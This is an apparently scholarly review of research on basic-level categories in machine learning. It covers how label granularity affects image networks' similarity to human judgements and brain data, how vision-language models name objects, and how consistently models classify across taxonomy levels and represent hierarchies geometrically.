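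This result is less clear when compared with other networks. Peterson and colleagues note that in an earlier study, a different network trained only on fine labels fit about as well as their basic-label network. In *Evaluating (and Improving) the Correspondence Between Deep Neural Networks and Human Representations*, Peterson, Abbott and Griffiths (2018) also found that networks trained on fine labels capture more of the pattern in people's ratings than a direct comparison shows. When they adjusted the weight of each of a network's internal features to fit the ratings, the share of variation the network explained rose from 58% to 84% for animals and from 19% to 67% for furniture. Part of the effect of basic labels may be to change how strongly a network represents information it would also have learned from fine labels.

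The other test concerned new words. In a 2007 experiment, Fei Xu and Joshua Tenenbaum showed people a Dalmatian, called it a "dax" and asked them to pick out other daxes. People chose other Dalmatians and often dogs of other breeds. After seeing three Dalmatians called "dax", they chose fewer dogs of other breeds.

To simulate this, Peterson and colleagues assumed that the probability of calling a picture a dax is proportional to e^(−nd), where d is the distance between the picture and the average of the examples in the network's representation, and n is the number of examples. The networks trained with basic labels extended the word to other breeds much as people did, while the network with only fine labels hardly did so. All of them extended the word less readily after three examples, but the formula largely guarantees this, since n multiplies the distance. The evidence about labels is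 therefore how readily each network extended the word to another breed, such as a poodle. A network that has learned to group all dogs together would be expected to do this. The simulation left out other animals, so it couldn't show whether a network trained on "animal" would go too far and call a cat a dax.

### Broad labels compared with basic ones

Any labels broader than breeds might have a benefit over fine labels. *Use of superordinate labels yields more robust and human-like visual representations* (Ahn, Zelinsky and Lupyan, 2021) compared basic and superordinate labels on the same pictures. It used 30 basic categories, such as "lion" and "lemon", grouped into 10 superordinate ones, such as "mammal" and "fruit". Small networks learned one set of labels, or both in either order. The first two columns of results in the table show how accurately a probe could read each level from the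 finished representation.

| Training labels | Basic categories | Superordinate categories | Correlation with brain activity | Agreement with people on the odd one out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic only | 87% | 90% | 0.50 | 56% |
| Superordinate only | 80% | 93% | 0.42 | 59% |
| Basic, then superordinate | 85% | 94% | 0.50 | 62% |
| Superordinate, then basic | 86% | 93% | 0.54 | 62% |

The last column covers cases in which people chose the odd one out of three things from one superordinate category, such as a lemon, an orange and a banana. The network trained with only basic labels agreed least with people on these sets, although basic labels might be expected to help most there. However, there were only ten such sets, and the differences were not statistically reliable. When all three things came from different superordinate categories, the network trained with only superordinate labels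 agreed with people 63% of the time, compared with 59% for the one trained with only basic labels, a statistically reliable difference.

Networks trained on superordinate labels and then basic ones best matched brain scans from three people, but their advantage was reliable only over networks trained on superordinate labels alone. They also performed best on noisy or blurred pictures.

In this experiment, basic labels mainly help the network tell basic categories apart, which they teach directly. Even this advantage is limited, because the probe could identify the basic category 80% of the time in a network that had never been given a label such as "lion". Ahn and colleagues conclude that the benefits that Wang and Cottrell, and Peterson and colleagues, had attributed to basic labels come from coarse labels in general.

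They support this with a control that used meaningless broad categories, such as one combining flutes, lemons and lions. Networks trained on these categories and then on the basic ones were sometimes about as robust, and as similar to the brain, as networks trained first on real superordinate categories. Some of the benefit may therefore come from training in two stages, whatever the first stage teaches. By contrast, Wang and Cottrell found that random categories helped no more than longer training, although they measured accuracy on ordinary pictures.

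### Eight classes without names

In *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models*, Yash Mehta and Michael Bonner made the labels much broader still. They took them from the representation of an already trained network, such as AlexNet or CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with text. They found the representation's principal components, the directions along which the pictures vary most, and divided all the pictures in half at the median of the first component. Dividing them all again at the median of the second component gave four classes, and six divisions gave 64.

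The first component of CLIP runs from natural to manufactured objects, and the second from big cats to fruit on branches. One of the four classes therefore contains every picture on the natural side of the first median and the big-cat side of the second. These classes differ from superordinate categories like "animal" or "furniture". Pictures are assigned individually, so two photographs of the same kind of thing can end up in different classes.

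Mehta and Bonner trained new networks from scratch on about a million ImageNet pictures, using 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 of these classes, or the original 1,000. Everything else about the training stayed the same. They compared the results with three sets of data:

- brain scans of eight people looking at photographs of natural scenes
- recordings from the visual cortex of two macaques looking at pictures of objects
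- 4.7 million judgements in which about 12,000 people chose the odd one out of three objects, covering 1,854 kinds of object in all

Networks trained on as few as eight classes matched or exceeded the 1,000-class network in their similarity to higher visual areas in both people and macaques, and they agreed clearly better with the human judgements. With labels from CLIP, even a two-class network agreed with the judgements better than the 1,000-class network did. The eight-class network also scored higher than all the larger pretrained models compared, including CLIP, though Mehta and Bonner did not test those differences statistically. Networks trained on coarse labels for just 10,000 pictures agreed with people better than the 1,000-class network trained on the full set.

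The pattern also held for three more modern kinds of network. But the coarse networks' advantage in matching brain activity depends on the method of comparison. When Mehta and Bonner reweighted each network's features to predict people's brain activity, networks trained on eight classes came close to the 1,000-class network, and those trained on 32 matched it. As with the reweighted ratings of animals and furniture, the fine-label network seems to contain much of the relevant information but to give it less weight.

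The way images are divided into classes matters as well as the number of classes. As a control, Mehta and Bonner applied the same procedure to raw pixels, which produced classes based on properties such as brightness and colour. Networks trained on those classes resembled higher visual cortex less than an untrained network did. The successful labels came from models that had already learned a lot about pictures, so the new networks might have gained some of that knowledge indirectly through the labels.

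Two further tests address this concern. In one, Mehta and Bonner sorted the ImageNet classes into eight groups by whether the thing is natural or artificial, small or large, and found indoors or outdoors. Networks trained on these eight labels matched those trained on the 1,000 classes in similarity to the human brain and agreed better with the judgements, but did slightly worse than networks trained on eight classes from CLIP.

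The other test replaced every ImageNet class with its ancestor at a fixed depth in the WordNet tree, which gave 2, 3, 4, 10, 20 or 57 classes. The networks' similarity to people rose with the number of classes. Networks trained on 10 or more classes agreed with the human judgements better than the 1,000-class network did, but only the one trained on 57 was more similar to the brain. Exceeding the 1,000-class network therefore took more classes when they were ordinary broad categories than when they were taken from CLIP. The 57 classes are also not a test of the basic level, because no single depth in WordNet corresponds to it. Wang and Cottrell found "fish" nine steps above the bottom of the tree, "dog" five and "wolf" two.

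The networks' accuracy on their own tasks doesn't explain these results. It fell as the number of classes rose and varied widely with the source of the labels, yet networks trained on labels from different sources matched people's similarity judgments about equally well. A network that matches people's judgments of which things are alike may still be useless for naming them. The eight-class network has no outputs for "dog" or "beagle", and Mehta and Bonner accept that recognising finer categories requires further learning.

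### Which differences the similarity tests reward

Broad labels may do well partly because researchers collected the judgements by asking people to pick the odd one out of three random objects. These are usually quite different kinds of thing, such as a gorilla, an engine and a stick of asparagus. People can choose from broad differences alone, so a network that represents those differences strongly will agree with them. Mehta and Bonner found that the eight-class network did better for 82% of the individual kinds of object, but they compared each kind with all the others, so broad differences still counted heavily.

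*Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* (Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues, 2025) tested three kinds of judgement separately. In the study, 473 people chose the odd one out of three ImageNet pictures, and five people judged each set. Some sets came from three different categories, some from a single category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. The table shows how often a model made the same choice as most people, and how often one person agreed with the majority of the others. Guessing would give 33%.

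| Pictures | People | Models before extra training | Models after extra training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different categories | 62% | 36–57% | 66–69% |
| One category | 66% | 46–63% | 59–63% |
| Two from one category, one from another | 89% | 70–94% | up to 93% |

The original models included classifiers trained on ImageNet's 1,000 labels. The largest did best, at 94%, when two pictures shared a category, a task close to what it had been trained to do. A medium-sized classifier did little better than guessing when all three categories were different. This fits the idea that training on fine labels teaches a network to separate classes but not which classes are alike. However, none of the three kinds of question isolates the basic level. People comparing a dog, a cat and a chair could rely on the broader category "animal", and people comparing pictures from one category need to use differences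 within it.

The extra training used human judgements instead of new category labels. Muttenthaler and colleagues adjusted one model's representation to fit the odd-one-out choices people had made in the large collection. They then used this model to generate answers for 10 million new sets of ImageNet pictures, and trained other models to reproduce those answers. The biggest improvements were on questions with three different categories. The models could exceed the 62% for people because answers were compared with the majority choice, which individual people often don't share.

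Pictures from the same basic category tended to move closer together in the models' representations. Those that shared only a superordinate category moved somewhat closer, and those from different superordinate categories moved apart. For example, one classifier had represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with the same colours or textures, but afterwards represented them as more like other animals.

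The extra training made the models more accurate as well as more similar to people. When they had to learn new classes from one example each, they did better after the extra training in 32 of 40 comparisons. In Mehta and Bonner's experiments, by contrast, accuracy did not predict similarity.

Muttenthaler and colleagues also tested models trained on ecoset and found that they matched people's choices very poorly. Mehrer and colleagues found a modest advantage for ecoset over ImageNet in networks of the same design, but a network can be closer to people than its ImageNet counterpart and still be far from them. Training on basic-level names is therefore not enough to make a network organise things as people do.

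## The level at which models name objects

An image classifier can only choose from a fixed set of labels. A vision-language model takes a picture and text as input and usually answers in text, so it can call a poodle an animal, a dog or a poodle. Researchers can therefore give it almost the same task as the students in Rosch's experiment, who wrote basic-level names for nearly every picture.

### Llama and Molmo on ecoset pictures

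In *Basic Category Usage in Vision Language Models*, Sawyer, Roberts and Moore (2025) tested two freely available models, Llama 3.2 Vision and Molmo 7B-D. They used 50 random pictures from each of the 565 categories in ecoset, the collection with basic-level labels, or 28,250 in all. They asked each model to describe the main subject in as few words as possible. An answer counted as basic-level if it contained the ecoset label, so "An airplane on a runway" counted for "airplane".

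A second prompt instructed the model to give the word for an expert on the object, claim to be one, and then describe the object as that expert.

| Share of answers with the basic-level name | Llama 3.2 Vision | Molmo |
|---|---|---|
| All pictures, plain prompt | 60% | 52% |
| Living things, plain prompt | 64% | 55% |
| Non-living things, plain prompt | 58% | 51% |
| All pictures, expert prompt | 54% | 49% |
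| Living things, expert prompt | 61% | 49.4% |
| Non-living things, expert prompt | 51% | 49.1% |

Sawyer and colleagues conclude that both models prefer the basic level, as people do. They also see in the results two finer patterns found in people, who use basic names less often for non-living things and less often when they are experts.

### What the counts can support

Sawyer and colleagues chose to count any rate above 50% as a preference for the basic level, because the basic category is the one people use most. But even 40% would be a preference if the remaining answers were evenly split between broad and narrow names. On the other hand, both models used basic names far less often than Rosch's students did, although the students were writing names rather than descriptions. The study also has no separate counts for broader and narrower names, so the other 40% of Llama's answers could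 be mostly narrower names like "poodle", mostly broader names like "animal", or mostly neither.

Many are probably neither, because the matching rule rejects synonyms and mistakes as well as names at other levels. A model that says "sofa" for a couch fails the test. The rule can also wrongly accept a name. "Polar bear" would pass as basic because it contains "bear". *On Large Multimodal Models as Open-World Image Classifiers* (Conti, Mancini and colleagues, 2025) shows how much such a rule can affect scores. It let 13 models name pictures freely and scored the answers both by string matching and with a language model as judge. On common objects and places, Qwen2-VL 7B scored 46% by string matching and 79% according to the judge. The judge's score is higher partly because it accepts correct but very general answers, such as "food" for a caprese salad.

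The request for "minimal words" may also favour basic names, which tend to be short. Without that request, the models wrote long descriptions that mixed levels, such as "passenger plane" followed by "plane". Sawyer and colleagues found no clear preference in these descriptions.

The expert prompt also left less room for naming the object. Sawyer and colleagues limited every answer to 30 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the model had to use some of them to state its profession. One answer began "Marinier. I am a Marinier" before it mentioned the anchor in the picture. If the limit cut an answer off before the object's name, the answer counted as not basic. The fall from 60% to 54% therefore doesn't show that Llama used narrow names more often. Tanaka and Taylor's dog and bird experts did, and testing for a comparable result in a model would require counting names like "beagle".

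The reported statistics also overstate the differences. A z statistic is the difference between two rates divided by the variation expected from chance, and values above about 2 are conventionally significant. For living versus non-living things, Sawyer and colleagues report 38 for Llama and 30 for Molmo, but their published counts, with 50 pictures per category, give about 7 and 4. For the plain prompt versus the expert prompt, they report 77 and 17, but the counts give about 14 and 7. These differences are still significant. Under the expert prompt, however, Molmo's rates for living and non-living things are almost the same, so the reported value of 9 should be below 1.

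Even the corrected values are calculated as if every picture were independent evidence, but a model that says "sofa" for one couch will probably say it for many of the other 49. If a model treated all 50 pictures of a category alike, the values of 7 and 4 for living against non-living things would shrink to about 1 and 0.6. The true values lie somewhere between these and the corrected ones. The comparison of prompts is less affected because it uses the same pictures twice.

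### The names people give

Testing whether models name things as people do also requires data on what people call the same pictures. Ordonez, Deng and colleagues (2013), in *From Large Scale Image Categorization to Entry-Level Categories*, built the first programs for predicting entry-level names, such as "penguin" for a penguin but "bird" for a robin. *Learning to Name Objects*, a later paper on the same problem, had eight people name each of 500 narrow ImageNet categories from a set of ten pictures. At least three of the eight agreed on a name for 447 of the categories. That is a low threshold, but these categories have many possible names. For example, a flesh fly is also an insect and an arthropod.

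Some of the popular names were wrong. For example, people called a rhea an ostrich, which is a different bird, not a broader category that includes rheas. A model that imitated people perfectly would therefore sometimes give names that are wrong at every level of the taxonomy.

People also disagree with one another. The ManyNames collection has about 35 names for each of 25,000 objects in photographs. *Naming, Describing, and Quantifying Visual Objects in Humans and LLMs* (Testoni, Sprott and Pezzelle, 2024) reports that over 90% of the objects received more than one name, with an average of 5.7 different names. For one piece of furniture, most people wrote "chair", about 30% wrote "sofa" and the rest wrote "couch" or "armchair". Only "armchair" differs from "chair" in level. "Sofa" names a different kind of furniture, and "couch" is a synonym for "sofa".

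Testoni and colleagues sampled ten answers per object from each of three older models and compared the spread of names with people's. On a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical, the best model, LLaVA, reached about 0.5. Comparing the spread of names is fairer than requiring a single correct word, but it doesn't distinguish a wrong level from an unusual synonym. Sorting both sets of names by level first would separate these two cases. This could also work outside English, since Kučerová and List (2025), in *Everybody Likes to Sleep*, linked 17 object-naming data sets that cover 30 languages.

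### Models often know a narrower name

A model may say "dog" because it can't identify the breed. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (Angheben, Berasi and colleagues, 2026) investigated this with pictures whose correct labels are narrow, such as "samoyed". A language model judged whether each answer was exact, slightly too broad ("warbler" for a golden-winged warbler), generic ("dog" for a samoyed) or wrong. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-VL 7B, excluding the few refusals.

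| Pictures and method | Exact or narrower | Slightly too broad | Generic | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers, food and pets, plain prompt | 40% | 4% | 39% | 15% |
| The same, told to "be specific" | 51% | 6% | 22% | 17% |
| The same, best of 64 answers | 74% | 5% | 19% | 2% |
| The same, after extra training on birds | 69% | 5% | 11% | 15% |
| Cars and aircraft, plain prompt | 4% | 13% | 75% | 8% |

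Angheben and colleagues take the best-of-64 result as evidence that the model has much of the knowledge it needs for narrower names. Some of that improvement could be luck, because the judge knew the correct label and a model that guesses 64 different breeds may name the right one.

The extra training is stronger evidence that the model can produce more specific names than it usually does. Angheben and colleagues used 3,000 pictures of birds and had the model answer each one ten times. They rewarded an answer only if it was at least as specific as the best of the ten, so the model got no reward for "bird" when it could produce "warbler", but was not pushed to guess when "bird" was its best answer. Afterwards it gave far more specific names for flowers, food and pets, with no increase in wrong answers. Pictures of birds can't have taught it the names of cat breeds, so it must have been able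 to produce many of these names already.

A small change in the question can also make answers more specific. When Conti and colleagues named the domain in the question, for example by asking "What type of flower is in this image?" instead of asking about an "object", an average of 12.5% of the generic answers became specific. Adding "Be specific" made the models they tested worse overall, but not the newer Qwen model.

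Angheben and colleagues count both "dog" and "animal" as generic, so none of this establishes that models stop at the basic level. *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers* (2026) covers newer models, including Qwen3-VL, but converts each free answer into the most similar class name in the data set, so its results don't show how general or specific the original name was. No published test seems to have measured the level at which the leading models of 2026 name objects yet, and results from models with 7 or 11 billion parameters may not hold for them.

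### Lists of narrower categories

Knowledge of narrow categories can also be tested without pictures. In *How Humans and LLMs Organize Conceptual Knowledge* (2025), Pedrotti, Rambelli and colleagues asked 365 Italian speakers to list as many types as they could of basic-level categories such as "dog" and "hammer". Each person saw 15 or 16 of the 187 category words. They gave 24,659 answers in total, including 1,696 distinct types that at least a tenth of the people shown the word had listed. The number of these types per word ranged from 1 for "sunflower" to 31 for "dog" and "pasta", so the vocabulary below the basic level is very uneven even in people.

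Eight models did the same task five times per word. Pedrotti and colleagues counted an answer as valid if it appeared at least once in a large collection of Italian web text.

| Model | Valid answers |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 82% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 74% |
| Mistral NeMo 12B | 69% |
| Idefics2 8B (also takes images) | 69% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% |
| LLaVA 7B (also takes images) | 57% |
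| Mistral 7B | 53% |

The figure for LLaVA is uncertain because the paper's text gives a different value, 44%. Averaged over the models, 85% of the answers were valid for food but only 52% for plants. People also produced the largest number of common types for food and the smallest for plants.

Many invalid answers extended a real pattern too far. Llama 3.1 70B, for example, extrapolated from names like "Douglas fir" to "red California fir", which doesn't exist. The test is approximate, because a phrase can occur on the web without naming a type of the object, and a candelabrum with 13 arms, another rejected answer, could exist even if no one has written about it in Italian. But if a model's narrow names are this unreliable, "fir" is often the safer answer, and the model may prefer basic names partly because it can get them right.

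### Why a model would say "dog"

The simplest explanation for the rest of the preference is word frequency. A language model learns to predict text, so it may favour "dog" over "samoyed" because "dog" is much more common. Angheben and colleagues suggest a similar explanation for the generic answers they found. *Learning to Name Objects* directly tests how well frequency predicts the names people choose. One of its programs started from a narrow category and looked for a word that was common on the web but not too many steps up WordNet. For 37% of the categories, it chose the name that people preferred. It turned "whinchat", a small bird, into "chat", which is common for other reasons. Frequency alone also can't explain why people say "bird" for a sparrow and "penguin" for a penguin, since "bird" is equally common in both cases.

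Imitation of captions could explain that difference. Vision-language models learn from pictures paired with text, and the people who wrote the text presumably called penguins "penguins". On this explanation, a model's choice of name depends on how common the word is in captions of similar pictures. A second program in *Learning to Name Objects* learned from a million captioned photographs. It matched people's names for only 33% of the categories, partly because it picked up words for things that appear alongside the object, such as "flower" for an African bee. But it did better than a program guided by word frequency at predicting the nouns people would write for a whole photograph.

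A third possibility is that the model chooses a name that would let a listener pick out the object, as people do. In *Animal, dog, or dalmatian?* (Graf, Degen and colleagues, 2016), 28 pairs of people played an online game. Both players saw the same three pictures, and one had to tell the other which was the target. Speakers mostly called a dalmatian "dalmatian" when another picture showed a greyhound, and "dog" when there was no other dog. Rosch's students wrote "chair" even when their packets contained two kinds of chair, but nobody had to find a picture from their answers.

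Graf and colleagues describe the speaker's choice with a formula. Each name gets a score,

score = λ × ln P(listener picks the target | name) − cost

where the cost is higher for long and rare words, and λ sets how much being understood matters. The speaker uses each name with a probability proportional to e^score. Suppose the listener chooses at random among the pictures that fit the name. If a dalmatian appears with a greyhound and a squirrel, "animal" succeeds a third of the time, "dog" half the time and "dalmatian" always. If it appears with a squirrel and a chair, "dog" always succeeds too. With a chair and a basketball, even "animal" is enough, and only the cost distinguishes the three names. The full model replaces the yes-or-no fit with people's ratings of how typical each picture is of each name, and its predictions correlated at 0.79 with speakers' choices for individual targets.

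People preferred "dog" even when "animal" would have been enough. Graf and colleagues attribute this preference to word length and frequency, because basic names tend to be short and common. In their communicative account, what the listener needs to know explains only departures from the basic level. Length and frequency may not fully explain the preference, because their model predicted more broad names than people used, and in Rosch's comparisons the broad word was often more common in print.

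Colour names also depend on context. In *Why do objects have many names?*, Gualdoni and Boleda (2024) analysed a similar game with colour chips and found that English speakers used more specific words for the same chip, such as "magenta" instead of "purple", when the alternatives looked more like it. They found no such effect in Chinese, but had only 60 usable descriptions.

These explanations are hard to separate in ordinary data, because speakers' choices determine which words are common. Choe and Papafragou (2025) conclude that broad and basic nouns differ in how informative they are, and that this affects where they occur in text. A model that only reproduces word frequencies would therefore still reflect the choices speakers made in order to be understood.

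### An experiment that would separate the accounts

Experimenters could separate the explanations by inventing objects with names at three levels, as Murphy and Smith did with their fictitious tools. The names would be equally long, and the model would learn them from new training material. The broad name would be the most common in text without pictures, and the middle name would be the most common in captions, which would all accompany pictures of a single object. The experimenters would then show the model a target next to another object from the same middle category and ask it to name the target so that a listener could find it. A model that follows text frequency should give the broad name, one that imitates captions should give the middle name, and one that adapts to the listener's task should give the narrow name, since only that name would identify the target.

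Experimenters could show the same target next to unrelated objects to test whether the model's name for it changes with the alternatives. Swapping the roles of the three levels would rule out a general bias toward one of them. The experimenters would also have to check that the model can match all three names to the right pictures, and count broad, middle, narrow and wrong answers separately.

A model trained on human language might pass this test because its training data includes many descriptions in which people name the breed when two dogs are present. Passing would show that the model adapts its names to a listener, but not how it learned to. Finding out how would require training a model from scratch on data without such descriptions. An easier first step would be to give existing models the pictures that Graf and colleagues used and check whether they switch from "dog" to "dalmatian"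 when a greyhound appears.

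## Whether models agree with themselves from one level to the next

A model that picks the right species for a picture can still be wrong about the animal's family. Tan, Qing and Gong (2025), in *The LLM Bottleneck*, give the example of a vision-language model that recognises an anemone fish but not that it is a vertebrate. A model that names a picture in its own words usually gives only one name, so researchers have to ask about the same picture at every level to find such contradictions.

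### One score for all the levels

Hierarchical consistent accuracy (HCA) is the share of pictures for which a model answers correctly at every level of a taxonomy. Each answer counts as 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The product of the answers for one picture is 1 only if all of them are right, and the measure averages these products over all N pictures:

HCA = (1/N) × Σ (level 1 × level 2 × … × level L)

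Suppose a model is right 90% of the time at each of six levels. If its errors at different levels are independent, its HCA, the share of pictures it gets right at all six levels, is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. HCA rises to 90% if the model fails on the same pictures at every level, and falls to 40% if it never makes more than one mistake on a picture.

HCA also penalises mistakes that don't involve a contradiction. A model that takes a poodle for a beagle gets no credit for the picture, even if it correctly answers "dog" and "mammal". Dividing HCA by accuracy at the finest level removes these cases. The result is the share of pictures labelled correctly at the finest level that are also labelled correctly at every broader level.

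### A million multiple-choice questions

Tan and colleagues wrote roughly a million four-option questions covering six taxonomies and four image datasets. All four options came from the same level of the taxonomy, and the wrong ones were the incorrect names that best matched the picture according to SigLIP, a CLIP-style model. This made the test especially hard for SigLIP. On iNaturalist, a dataset of plant and animal photographs labelled by species, it chose the right species for 13% of the animals, below the 25% expected from guessing.

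In the table, "all" means HCA and "finest" means accuracy at the narrowest level. BioCLIP2 is a CLIP-style model specialised in biology.

| Model | iNaturalist animals: all | Finest | ImageNet artifacts: all | Finest | Birds: all | Finest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 64% | 28% | 86% | 82% | 87% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 36% | 54% | 21% | 86% | 66% | 75% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 32% | 52% | 25% | 84% | 57% | 68% |
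| OpenCLIP | 1% | 24% | 9% | 84% | 4% | 80% |
| BioCLIP2 | 42% | 96% | 1% | 55% | 56% | 93% |

When GPT-4o chose the right species of animal, it still made at least one mistake at a broader level about a third of the time. Even 92% accuracy at each of the five broader levels would produce this rate if the errors were independent.

The iNaturalist and bird questions also test unusual knowledge, because their broader levels are biological ranks such as order and family. A model has to know that a blue jay belongs to the order Passeriformes, which many people who recognise a blue jay don't know. A model could therefore fail these questions even if it always identifies a blue jay as a bird.

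Tan and colleagues report their main results for the finest level and the whole path, but not separately for the levels in between, so these results can't show a basic-level advantage. Biological ranks would be a poor test of one anyway. In the bird collection, for example, "bird" applies to every picture and is not one of the four levels.

Larger models contradicted themselves less on iNaturalist animals. When Qwen2.5-VL identified an animal correctly, it also got every broader category right 47% of the time at 7 billion parameters, 57% at 32 billion and 66% at 72 billion. Consistency did not improve steadily with size on artifacts. The newest models tested, Qwen3-VL and Qwen3-Omni, are from 2025, and there seem to be no comparable results for the leading models of late 2026. The results therefore show that a capable model can have this problem, but not how common it still is.

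### Looking for the cause

Tan and colleagues tried to find out which part of the models was responsible. Changing the wording of the questions made little difference, even when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning or included the complete bird taxonomy. *Learning Consistent Taxonomic Classification through Hierarchical Reasoning* (2026), which uses the same measure, reports that including the finest-level classification in the prompt did help.

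Tan and colleagues trained a separate probe for each level on the activity that pictures produced in Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They took this activity from the part that processes the picture, the part that converts the result for the language model, and the language model's last layer. At all three points, the probes were more accurate than the model's own answers and more consistent across levels, even though each had learned only one level. Loss of picture information along the way therefore doesn't explain the model's failures.

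A probe's success at identifying families doesn't show that the model represents families as such. A probe learns from labelled examples, so it can learn to match a pattern of activity to a Latin name even if the model itself doesn't connect the two. It might also just memorize which species belong to each family. To rule that out, researchers can test the probe on species it never saw in training, or check whether it learns random groups of species equally well. Even if it passes these tests, they show only that the information is available, not that the model uses it when it answers.

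In a third test, Tan and colleagues replaced each picture with its correct most specific name and gave the questions to the language model alone. The table compares the results with how consistently the models answered when shown pictures, counting only pictures for which their most specific answer was correct.

| Taxonomy | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B, name | GPT-4o, picture | GPT-4o, name |
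|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist animals | 47% | 52% | 67% | 97% |
| ImageNet animals | 70% | 68% | 79% | 90% |
| Birds | 67% | 64% | 94% | 99% |
| ImageNet artifacts | 19% | 35% | 32% | 42% |

For animals and birds, Qwen did about as badly with the name as with the picture, which supports Tan and colleagues' conclusion that the language model is the bottleneck. The evidence for this is weaker for artifacts and for plants, where Qwen got 42% with pictures and 64% with names. Training on pictures had not damaged the language models, since the versions from before that training did about as badly or worse. Yet probes could recover the plant taxonomy almost perfectly from the deeper layers of Qwen's language model, even when the input was only a species name.

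Unlike the other models, GPT-4o answered nearly all the taxonomy questions correctly when given the species name, so a lack of taxonomic knowledge can't explain most of its mistakes with pictures. Perhaps it doesn't identify the species first when asked only for the family, which would also explain why putting the most specific classification in the prompt helps other models. Tan and colleagues limit their diagnosis to open models because they couldn't separate GPT-4o's language model from the rest of the system or examine its internal activity.

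Even GPT-4o scored only 42% on artifacts when given their names. This may be partly because the WordNet taxonomy groups artifacts under categories that people rarely use, such as "instrumentality".

Tan and colleagues further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the plant questions with pictures. Its HCA on plants rose by 12 percentage points with pictures and by 21 with names alone. They take the larger gain with names as further evidence that the language model is the bottleneck. But the model chose the right species for fewer than half of the pictures, which limited how far its HCA with pictures could rise. Among correctly identified plants, consistency rose from 42% to 62%, nearly as much as with names. The training shows that a model can learn some of the missing links, though the improvement on birds was only about 2 points with either pictures or names.

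### Broad categories as directions

Tan and colleagues also found that the categories are arranged in an orderly way inside Qwen's language model. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) had predicted this arrangement from how a language model chooses its next word. The model turns the text so far into a vector (a list of numbers) and has another vector for every token in its vocabulary. To score a token, it multiplies the matching numbers in the two vectors and adds up the results. The token's probability is proportional to e raised to this sum, which is called the dot product.

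Park and colleagues define a direction for "animal" by what it should do. Adding it to the text's vector should make animal words more probable without changing the odds of one animal against another. If someone adds α times the direction v, the odds of "dog" against "cat" are multiplied by

e^(α × (v · dog − v · cat))

The odds stay the same only if v · dog equals v · cat. The dot product of v with the difference between "dog" and "cat" is then zero, so v is orthogonal (at right angles) to that difference. In general, the direction for a broad category is orthogonal to the differences among its members.

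A simplified example needs only three numbers per category:

- animal: (1, 0, 0)
- dog: (1, 1, 0)
- bird: (1, −1, 0)
- poodle: (1, 1, 1)
- beagle: (1, 1, −1)

The difference between "dog" and "bird" is (0, 2, 0), which is orthogonal to "animal". The difference between "poodle" and "beagle" is (0, 0, 2), which is orthogonal to both "animal" and "dog". Adding "animal" to the text's vector raises the scores of all five by 1, so animals become more likely, but poodles don't become more likely relative to beagles. Each narrow category's vector is the broader category's vector plus a correction. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025) designed an autoencoder around this structure in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*.

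Park and colleagues estimated vectors for more than 900 WordNet categories in the Gemma and LLaMA-3 language models and found the predicted right angles. In slides for the same paper, Choe, Veitch and colleagues (2025) show that categories close together in WordNet have similar vectors in Gemma. The method works only for categories with single-token names. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to include longer names, such as "Babe Ruth" in the category "baseball player".

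### Right angles by chance

*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* argues that the right angles between Gemma's vectors may not be evidence of anything about language models. Each vector has 2,048 numbers, and random vectors with that many numbers are nearly always close to orthogonal. Replacing Gemma's token vectors with random, untrained ones produced the same pattern.

Responding to a similar objection, Park agreed that the original experiments had too few comparisons and added new ones. When Park paired each category with a random broader one, the right angles disappeared, so vector length can't be the whole explanation. But the right angles remained when Park shuffled the words among categories. After shuffling, a "narrow category" might contain "dog", "sandwich" and "running", and a "broad category" might contain those three plus "France", "scientist" and "diamond".

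Overlap alone can have this effect. Suppose the six words have mutually orthogonal vectors of length 1, and a category's vector is the average of its words' vectors. The dot product of the broad category's vector with itself is 6 × (1/6)² = 1/6. Its dot product with the narrow category's vector is 3 × (1/3) × (1/6), which is also 1/6. The broad category's vector is therefore orthogonal to the difference between the two category vectors, even though the word vectors have no similarity to one another.

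Park therefore estimated the broad and narrow vectors from separate sets of words. With separate sets, the dot product between the two categories in the calculation above would fall to 0, and the right angle would disappear. It did disappear for the shuffled categories but remained for the real ones. This is good evidence that the arrangement depends on meaning, but much weaker evidence that the model has a special mechanism for hierarchies.

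*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, 2026) offers a simpler explanation. Words close together in WordNet tend to appear near each other in text. For a small taxonomy of organisms, Nava and Wyart fit the co-occurrence score of two words d steps apart as 1.967 × e^(−1.235d). By this formula, "bird" scores about 1.97 with itself, 0.17 with "fish" (two steps away) and 0.01 with "flower" or "tree" (four steps away).

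The strength of each distinction is the sum of the scores within a group minus the sum of those outside it, as in the theory of learning order. For these four words alone, it is about 2.1 for animals against plants and 1.8 for birds against fish. Nava and Wyart prove that if the scores in a regular tree are positive and fall steadily with distance, the broadest split is always the strongest, so a middle level can't come first. They found the predicted pattern in word2vec, an older method that derives word vectors from co-occurrence, and in Gemma's token vectors.

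The arrangement doesn't guarantee correct answers. Tan and colleagues found it in Qwen2.5-7B both before and after training with pictures, and both versions did poorly on the taxonomy questions. Gemma, one of the models in which Park and colleagues had first found the arrangement, also did poorly.

### Going up and going down

A model might also represent the step from "dog" to "animal" differently from the step to "beagle". *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) gave three language models pairs of words in short neutral sentences and trained probes to classify the second word as a hypernym, hyponym, synonym or antonym of the first, or as unrelated. In the largest model, Llama 3.1 8B, probes on the best layer reached 84% accuracy for hyponyms and 75% for hypernyms, compared with 20% for guessing. The probes may have relied partly on how general the second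 word was, because "animal" is more likely to be a hypernym than "beagle" is, whatever the first word.

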